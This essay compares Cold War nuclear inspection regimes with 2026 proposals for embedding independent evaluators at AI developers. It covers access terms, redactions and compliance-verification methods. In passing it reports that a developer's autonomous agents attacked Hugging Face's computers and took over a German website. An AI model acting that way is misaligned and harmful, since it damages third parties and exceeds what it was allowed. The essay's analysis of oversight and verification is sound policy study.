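Few American officials expected the Kremlin to accept the whole American inspection package. Once it seemed likely to, the officials responsible for protecting American secrets began to object. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) reported that Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, told defence writers on 5 August that the prospect of Soviet inspectors walking through American factories was dividing the intelligence agencies. One plan under discussion would have given the host two hours' notice of an inspection. Parts of the intelligence community wanted exemptions.

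According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, the CIA, the FBI, the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, demanded a ban on challenge inspections wherever inspectors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany did not want Soviet teams near their own sensitive bases. The United States dropped its demand for resident inspectors at missile plants and scaled back its plans for short-notice visits. According to Dewey's summary, the new position allowed these visits only at a handful of facilities named in advance, none of them in Europe.

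The State Department denied that it had softened anything. Its spokeswoman pointed out that Gorbachev had agreed in July to give up the missiles worldwide. With no legal missiles left, she said, cheating would be easier to detect, so fewer inspections would be needed. The argument was sound, but the officials who spoke to the newspaper called it secondary to the objections of the agencies and allies. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, said in an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* that the Soviets must not use verification to acquire "a great deal more of our technology". Khrushchev had made the same complaint about inspectors and launch pads. The final treaty restored resident inspectors, largely because of the problem at Votkinsk, but it provided for 30 people at one plant instead of the some 200 at several plants that Washington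 had first wanted.

The American objectors were guarding technology and methods of collecting intelligence, which American newspapers did not print. They were not trying to hide a weak force or the number of American missiles, which Soviet officials could learn from congressional hearings and the trade press. In 1951 the CIA had already warned that Moscow would gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research. An open country has fewer secrets for an inspector to expose, but its agencies may defend them as stubbornly as a closed country's agencies do.

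An open country also has a legal difficulty that the Soviet government did not face, because private companies may have a right to keep inspectors out, and Soviet factory directors had none. Such companies made many American weapons, and Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas said that Congress would have to pass a law before Soviet inspectors could enter their plants. The Pentagon doubted that a law was needed.

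The two sides similarly reversed positions over inspecting ships. Moscow wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles at sea and offered inspections to enforce the limits, but the US Navy, which would neither confirm nor deny that any ship carried nuclear weapons, opposed the inspections. In July 1989 the Soviet navy let American scientists bring a radiation detector aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea, where they detected a nuclear warhead through the wall of a missile launcher.

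These episodes give some support to Tsarapkin's charge that the West demanded inspection because it expected a refusal. In 1987 some officials had evidently found it easier to ask for open access when they thought Moscow would say no. But Washington reduced its demands and then signed a treaty that provided for hundreds of inspections, which officials who wanted only a pretext would not have done. The conduct of officials in Weinberger's time also does not show why those in Kennedy's time demanded inspection.

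### Measuring each other's bombs

The United States and the Soviet Union made their first official visits to each other's nuclear tests in 1988. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons, but the two countries had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of probable violations based on distant seismic readings. Some American seismologists thought the government was overestimating the size of Soviet tests, because the hard rock under Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada.

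The two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment to compare methods of measuring nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans favoured using a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The results supported the seismologists who thought that Washington had been exaggerating Soviet yields. Soviet secrecy had therefore made a false accusation against Moscow harder to disprove.

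In 1990 the two governments signed a protocol that made the experiment's inspections routine. For any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, the other side could send inspectors to examine the rock around the site. Above 50 kilotons, it could measure the explosion directly with a cable placed near the bomb. The cable might pick up signals that revealed something about the bomb's design, so the inspectors had to bring two identical sets of equipment. The host chose which set they would use and could examine the other. A similar rule would have answered much of Moscow's concern in 1963 about sealed black boxes.

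The protocol took effect on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so the Americans never had a Soviet test to inspect under the new rules.

### Why Moscow changed

Gorbachev's arrival best explains why Moscow accepted inspectors when it did. The Soviet Union had reached rough parity with the United States more than ten years before he took office, and satellites had been photographing it for a quarter of a century. Neither changed much between November 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks, and 1987, when Moscow accepted inspectors at its missile bases. According to Brookings, it is plausible that the talks would have gone very differently if either of Gorbachev's two immediate predecessors had lived longer. Gorbachev himself later criticised the old Soviet diplomatic style as "toughness for toughness' sake".

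Gorbachev also had a motive that his predecessors had lacked for most of their time in office. Pershing II missiles were now in West Germany, and Soviet leaders feared that they could strike Moscow within minutes. The National Security Archive writes that the Soviet military supported the treaty for this reason, although many officers resented losing the new SS-23, a shorter-range missile. Accepting inspectors in 1987 helped Gorbachev remove the weapons that worried his generals most, whereas a few inspections in 1963 would have gotten Khrushchev a test ban that removed no American weapons.

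Soviet records from early 1987 deal more with politics than with inspectors. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, urged him to separate the INF talks from the disputes over long-range weapons and missile defence. He argued that Reagan was weak at home and might not sign anything without a new initiative, and that the Soviet Union was about to damage its reputation in Europe by resuming nuclear tests. He assumed that concessions would not affect Soviet security. The Politburo agreed to the separation the next day.

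A Soviet adviser could hardly have made that assumption in 1961. Brookings argues that long-range missiles allowed each side to keep deterring the other even after it had scrapped everything covered by the treaty. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, parity had increased the amount of openness Moscow could safely accept, but it did not determine whether a leader would accept it.

Mobile missiles also made inspection less risky for Moscow. Unlike Khrushchev's fixed launchers, the SS-20 and SS-25 travelled on trucks and could leave their bases in a crisis. An American who had visited a base in peacetime would not know where its missiles were after they left.

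Better reconnaissance is a weaker explanation for Moscow's change of position. Satellites had left inspectors less to discover about fixed launchers, which made inspectors less dangerous, but mobile missiles restored some of the secrecy. Carlucci said in 1987 that Washington did not know how many missiles the Soviets might have hidden. If secrecy had been its only concern, Moscow should have become more reluctant to admit inspectors.

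Scientists may have helped by giving Gorbachev a low-risk trial of foreign monitoring. The American seismologists had worked near Semipalatinsk for two months without serious harm when Moscow signed the Stockholm Document. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, one of the project's Soviet organisers, advised Gorbachev on arms control, but he could arrange the project only because Gorbachev approved of it. The Politburo papers of 1987 credit Gorbachev's diplomacy and European opinion, and contain no sign that the stations had changed anyone's mind about inspecting missile bases.

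The asymmetry argument therefore holds only in part. Parity made exposure less dangerous, and the Soviet objection weakened after parity arrived. But the Soviet government could still refuse inspectors for years out of habit after reaching parity, and the American government, though stronger and more open, raised its own objections within months.

### How the 1996 treaty deals with spying

After the Cold War, negotiators returned to the comprehensive test ban that Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to conclude. In 1996 the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions and provides for on-site inspection. The negotiators had to satisfy countries that feared espionage, and they addressed most of the Soviet complaints of the early 1960s.

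| | American terms, March 1963 | Treaty of 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on an inspection | The other nuclear side | 30 of 51 members of an elected council |
| Limit on number | Seven a year | None, but only one at a time in each country |
| Team | 20 to 28, about half from the rival side | Up to 40, none from the accusing or the inspected country |
| Largest search area | 500 sq km | 1,000 sq km |
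| Length | Several weeks, longer with drilling | 60 days, with a possible 70 more |
| Secret sites | Host may exclude a defence installation | Host may restrict access to up to 50 sq km in all |

Any party may request an inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an American explanation of the treaty, says evidence for the request may come from the treaty's monitoring network, from national means such as satellites, or from both. Several governments had tried to exclude national means because the richest countries had the best satellites. The Executive Council must vote within 96 hours, and the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request, before the shorter-lived traces of an explosion disappear.

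The last major dispute was over how the council would vote on inspections. Some governments wanted an inspection to go ahead unless the council voted to stop it, and others wanted it to require the council's approval. Under the compromise, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour from the 51 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. No country has a veto, so Russia could not block an inspection of a secret test on its own. But North America and Western Europe hold only ten seats, so they would need the votes of 20 other members to send inspectors. Khrushchev had wanted a troika because he feared a Western majority, and this rule addresses that fear without giving the suspected country a way to block the inspection.

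Once inside the country, the team works under managed access, which lets the host protect unrelated secrets while showing that it has complied. The host may cover equipment, limit radiation measurements to those relevant to a nuclear explosion, and declare restricted sites of up to four square kilometres each. If a suspicious tremor occurred near a laboratory that designs submarines, for example, the host could close the laboratory and let the team take soil samples along the fence. If the inspectors showed that this was not enough, a few of them could go in for a specific task. The host may not use these rights to conceal a violation, and whenever it restricts access it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it has complied. The treaty also allows for constitutional limits on searches of private property, the issue that had troubled Bumpers.

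The team can use only equipment from an approved list. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the host may check each item at the border and turn away anything that lacks a certificate. This rule would have made it harder to bring in antennas like those hidden in Iraq. Host officials may accompany the team everywhere, supply their own photographer, receive copies of all the data, and keep any photograph that shows an unrelated sensitive site. Inspectors must return material that proves irrelevant, but they will still remember what they saw, as Kennedy's seismologists would have. The accusing country may also ask to send an observer, who can talk to his embassy throughout the visit. The host can refuse him, but the final report will record the refusal.

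Inspectors start with the least intrusive methods and need a separate majority vote before drilling for radioactive debris. After 25 days they must report to the council, which can end the search. If a country makes a frivolous or abusive request, the council can make it pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections or sit on the council. Stelle's terms, which let the Americans cancel an inspection at no cost, had no such deterrent.

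These rules have never been used to investigate an actual suspected test. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and in late 2026 it was still not in force. The United States and China signed in 1996 but have not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

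The monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) judges that the network can reliably detect all but the smallest nuclear tests in any environment. Inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force, because the council that would vote on requests does not yet exist. The treaty's staff have practised inspections in large field exercises, including one in 2008 at the old Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, and they planned another for 2025. In 2019 the head of the American Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably carrying out very small nuclear tests. Moscow denied it, and no government could demand an inspection to find out.

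## Where the parallel with inspecting AI developers and states holds and fails

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed that independent inspectors should work permanently inside the companies that build the most capable AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. To make a promise to slow down verifiable, Amodei wanted every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic committed to this immediately. Sam Altman, chief executive of its competitor OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, replied that his company would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

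The two companies soon raised a version of the Soviet objection. Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said the companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. The talks covered barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once and having the companies' own employees watch them work, much as Soviet observers would have accompanied a test-ban team.

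### What an inspection could expose

| Secret | Who would gain | How |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves) | Rival developers, hostile governments, criminals | They could run a copy without paying to train it, and remove its safeguards |
| Training methods | Rival developers, states that lag behind | They could skip expensive experiments and catch up |
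| Customer data | Customers' competitors, blackmailers, intelligence services | They could read confidential documents and conversations |
| Security arrangements | Anyone who wants to steal the weights | They could find the weak points |
| Size and use of a state's computing capacity | Rival states | They could judge who is ahead, tighten export controls, or choose targets for sabotage |

A developer can protect a model's weights from an inspector fairly easily, because the inspector can study the model on the developer's own computers without a copy. A thief could carry a copy away on a portable drive, since a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes.

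Training methods are harder to protect. To judge whether training rewarded deception, an evaluator may need to know how the developer trained the model. He will remember what he learns, and even a single sentence about which kind of data helped can be valuable. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

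Under a test ban, a host could hide a submarine laboratory without hiding a nuclear test, but an AI developer that conceals its training methods may also be concealing the evidence inspectors need. The IAEA's inspectors in Iran, who had to study the plants an attacker would most want to bomb, are a closer comparison to AI inspectors than a team looking for debris on Kamchatka.

Security inspections have the same problem. An inspector who checks whether thieves could steal a developer's model weights will learn how they might do it, and the list of weaknesses will be useful to a thief until the developer fixes those weaknesses.

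Inspecting states would threaten both kinds of secret. Counting the AI chips in a country's data centres would reveal its total computing capacity, which a treaty might require it to disclose. Seeing what the chips were doing might also expose codebreaking or weapons research unrelated to the treaty.

### The case for withholding information

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, has argued that disclosure could increase the danger that evaluators are trying to measure. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let it share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic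 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended this treatment, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

The argument is serious. If METR had published the methods, every developer could have used them, including those with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic could not have taken them back. With its rivals closer behind, Anthropic would have found it harder to slow down.

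Governments can add national security to this argument. Amodei says that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models better against theft. He also wants measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model. A government that takes this view would see a foreign inspector in an American data centre as a possible thief, and an American evaluator who has seen several companies' secrets as an attractive target for foreign intelligence.

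But a developer could use the same reasons to hide embarrassing evidence, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether the developer has done so. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. METR still published criticism of Anthropic, so the company does not seem to have used its right to redact simply to silence an awkward evaluator.

### The case that unchecked claims are not enough

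After reading a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and other internal data, METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

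If a law had required extra precautions at that threshold, then without outside reviewers Anthropic would have decided for itself whether the law applied to it. This could have caused trouble even if Anthropic was honest, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. A company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic then was, has financial reasons to prefer some of those interpretations.

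OpenAI gave investigators an incomplete record after a more serious incident. In July 2026 a group of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. Reuters reports that they needed six days over three visits, and that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had left after two days, they would have had to rely on the earlier set.

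Evaluators who depend on an invitation may also hold back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the attack, but acknowledged worrying about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. This worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The 1962 Soviet proposal to admit inspectors only at the host's invitation had a similar weakness, because a host that can refuse to invite an inspector again has some influence over what the inspector says. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

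An inspector who drilled into fresh radioactive debris would have had proof of a nuclear explosion, but access to an AI model would not give an evaluator similar proof that the model is safe. Good behavior in a test shows how the model behaves when someone is testing it. Alex Mallen of Redwood told reporters for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to be sure test results mean much outside the settings of the test. Inspectors are therefore better placed to check what a developer did, such as whether it ran the tests it had promised, than to certify that a model is safe. Amodei's proposal relies mostly on the first kind of check.

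### What access evaluators have obtained

Evaluators obtained much better terms during 2026. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

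Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have desks at the company, company hardware, and roughly the same access as its risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

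The six evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, meaning the design of their neural networks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR has also had to separate the team from the rest of its staff, so that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

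These rules resemble managed access but are weaker in one respect. Under the 1996 test-ban treaty, a host that closes off a site must try to show its compliance in some other way. METR may only complain about a redaction, so the public learns that something is missing but not whether it matters.

Anthropic has set up three tiers of access for evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need approval to publish.

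OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms at length. Depending on the task, evaluators may see unreleased models, source code and training data, and talk to the responsible engineers. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but they may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

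Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mowshowitz has a strong case, because when Altman promised to match Amodei's list, that check was the first task on it. OpenAI calls this a first phase and has discussed broader follow-up work with METR and Transluce.

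All of these arrangements are voluntary, as is the White House accord that President Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed on 29 September. They promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the one-page text does not specify how the reviews should work. Amodei has since asked for legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes five principles for it, including embedded evaluators and limits on how fast developers may let AI improve itself. The Decoder reports that he also wants a government agency to have the power to block dangerous models, and that Anthropic has supported state transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois.

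Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access, including to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission does not need a developer's invitation to use these powers, but the act does not provide for stationing its experts permanently in the developer's offices.

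There is much less inspection between rival governments. Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. Like the national networks in Tsarapkin's 1962 plan, a hotline carries only what each government chooses to report.

### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Engineers have proposed several ways for a developer or a state to show that it is obeying a rule without revealing how its models work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the American government to speed up the development of such methods so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements. None of the methods is ready to support a treaty, though some are much closer than others.

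Some checks could be built into the chips themselves. A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign messages that nobody else can forge. If a trusted computer sends the chip a challenge and receives the signed answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. Signed messages could also report how much a chip has computed or how many others it works with. Manufacturers already sell AI chips with signing features, which they designed to protect a customer's data in someone else's data centre. But a government that owns the chips could open them and attack the hardware. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University defeated similar protections in server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment.

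In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check AI training by re-running part of it. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on, a short code that changes if any weight changes but does not reveal the weights. The developer would keep a full record of the training. An inspector would compare that record with the fingerprints and repeat some of the steps to see whether they give the same result.

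An inspector could re-run a small part of a training record to check whether the developer trained the model as it claims. If the developer has falsified 100 of the record's 10,000 segments, an inspector who re-runs 200 at random has about an 87 per cent chance of choosing at least one false segment, and uses only 2 per cent of the original computing power. But the inspector's computer must handle the real weights and data, and small rounding differences between chips make exact repetition difficult.

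**Cryptographic proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation was correct without seeing the numbers in it. In principle, a developer could prove that it had trained a model under the agreed rules and disclose nothing else, which would suit a secretive party. The method is still far too slow. In 2024, cryptographers reported a system that took 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with ten million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, the same machine would need nearly three years to prove one step for a model with a trillion weights. Training takes many thousands of steps. Spreading the work over more machines would save time, but it would still be enormously expensive.

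**Secure rooms.** Inspectors could work in a sealed room on the host's premises and take out only an agreed result, such as whether a model had passed a test. This is the most mature of the four methods, since METR's desks at Anthropic are already a looser version of it. It also lets inspectors pursue questions that nobody thought of in advance. But an inspector who uses the host's computer has to trust that he is testing the real model. Seismic stations with only Soviet staff had the same weakness. If the inspectors bring their own computer, the host will fear a hidden transmitter. The two sides could borrow the 1990 testing protocol's rule of two identical sets of equipment, one for use and one for the host to examine.

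All four methods apply only to chips the inspector knows about, so they run into McCloy's problem of hidden totals. That problem may be easier to solve for chips than it was for missiles, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips and sales of those chips leave records. Smuggling and purchases before record-keeping began would still leave gaps.

### Who has most to lose

The Soviet Union's most important secrets were its weakness and the location of its missiles, neither of which was worth copying. A leading AI developer's most important secret is what makes it strong, so anyone who learns it can become stronger too.

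This reverses the asymmetry in the earlier launcher example, where the weaker side lost nearly its whole force if every location was revealed and the stronger side lost very little. Suppose one AI developer is six months ahead of another, and an inspector leaks each one's methods to the other. The follower may catch up by several months, while the leader learns little except where the follower has found something better. Coe and Vaynman's model covers both cases because it requires only that openness lets one side exploit the other, but in AI the stronger side may be the one that cannot safely open up. The American agencies that objected to Soviet inspectors in 1987 are therefore a better precedent than Khrushchev, because they too were protecting advanced technology.

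Anthropic, however, was near the front of the field when it became the first to offer employee-like access, which needs explaining if leaders have the most to lose. One reason is that METR does not build competing models, whereas about half of a test-ban team would have come from the rival side. Openness is evidently much less dangerous when inspectors do not work for the party that could exploit what they see. Anthropic also chose its evaluators and kept the right to redact. It may have expected to gain, since it was asking its competitors to accept the same checks and a slower pace.

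Companies in the same country also have a government above them, which can require every developer to admit inspectors and punish an inspector who leaks. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that banks do not choose their examiners. The United States and the Soviet Union had no government above them, so the Soviet case is a poor guide to inspections within a country that has a working legal system and a better guide to inspections between rival states.

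A state that lags in AI might hide its weakness for the same reasons Khrushchev did. Its rivals might be more cautious, for example, if they believed it had powerful cyberweapons, and inspectors could expose the bluff. But the state might also have a strength to hide. If it had obtained chips despite export controls, it would not want inspectors to count them, because its rivals could then find out how it got them and cut off the supply.

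Secrecy could also harm a lagging state. Amodei would support an American slowdown only if the United States stayed ahead of China, so the pace he would accept depends on what Americans believe about Chinese progress. A government that exaggerated its progress, or merely hid how far behind it was, could encourage the leading state to go faster. Khrushchev's boasts encouraged the United States to speed up its missile programmes.

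### Monitoring from outside

The nearest AI equivalent of national means is observing data centres. A large one needs hundreds of megawatts of electricity and a lot of cooling equipment, so satellites and power companies' records can reveal where it is and roughly how big it is. These sources cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, just as a seismograph could detect a tremor without identifying its cause.

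METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outside observers could miss a great deal. METR estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. An observer who counted Anthropic's chips, even accurately, would have had little reason to notice the acceleration.

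Outsiders can also test any model that a developer releases. But Anthropic had not released the models that were speeding up its research, and even METR knew them only by substitute codenames. A developer can therefore use its most capable systems for months before any outsider can query them.

Some accidents leave evidence outside the AI company, much as atmospheric nuclear tests sent radioactive debris across borders. The attack on Hugging Face left traces on the victim's computers. But an outsider who finds such evidence may not understand what it shows. Prothom Alo cites a Reuters report that rogue OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board, and that OpenAI officials kept the incident quiet.

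Employees are another source of information, and the Western argument about open societies relied on people like them. American AI researchers are less free to talk than that argument assumed, because they sign confidentiality agreements and can lose their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the dismissals may make their colleagues more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

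Governments could follow the example of the 1963 treaty and regulate only what they can monitor from outside, such as chip exports, the size of data centres and the models that companies release. Such rules would need few inspectors, but developers could still use unreleased models in their own research, just as the treaty let states keep testing underground. Amodei's first reason for wanting a slowdown was that AI had begun to help build its successors, and outsiders could see most of that work only through inspections.
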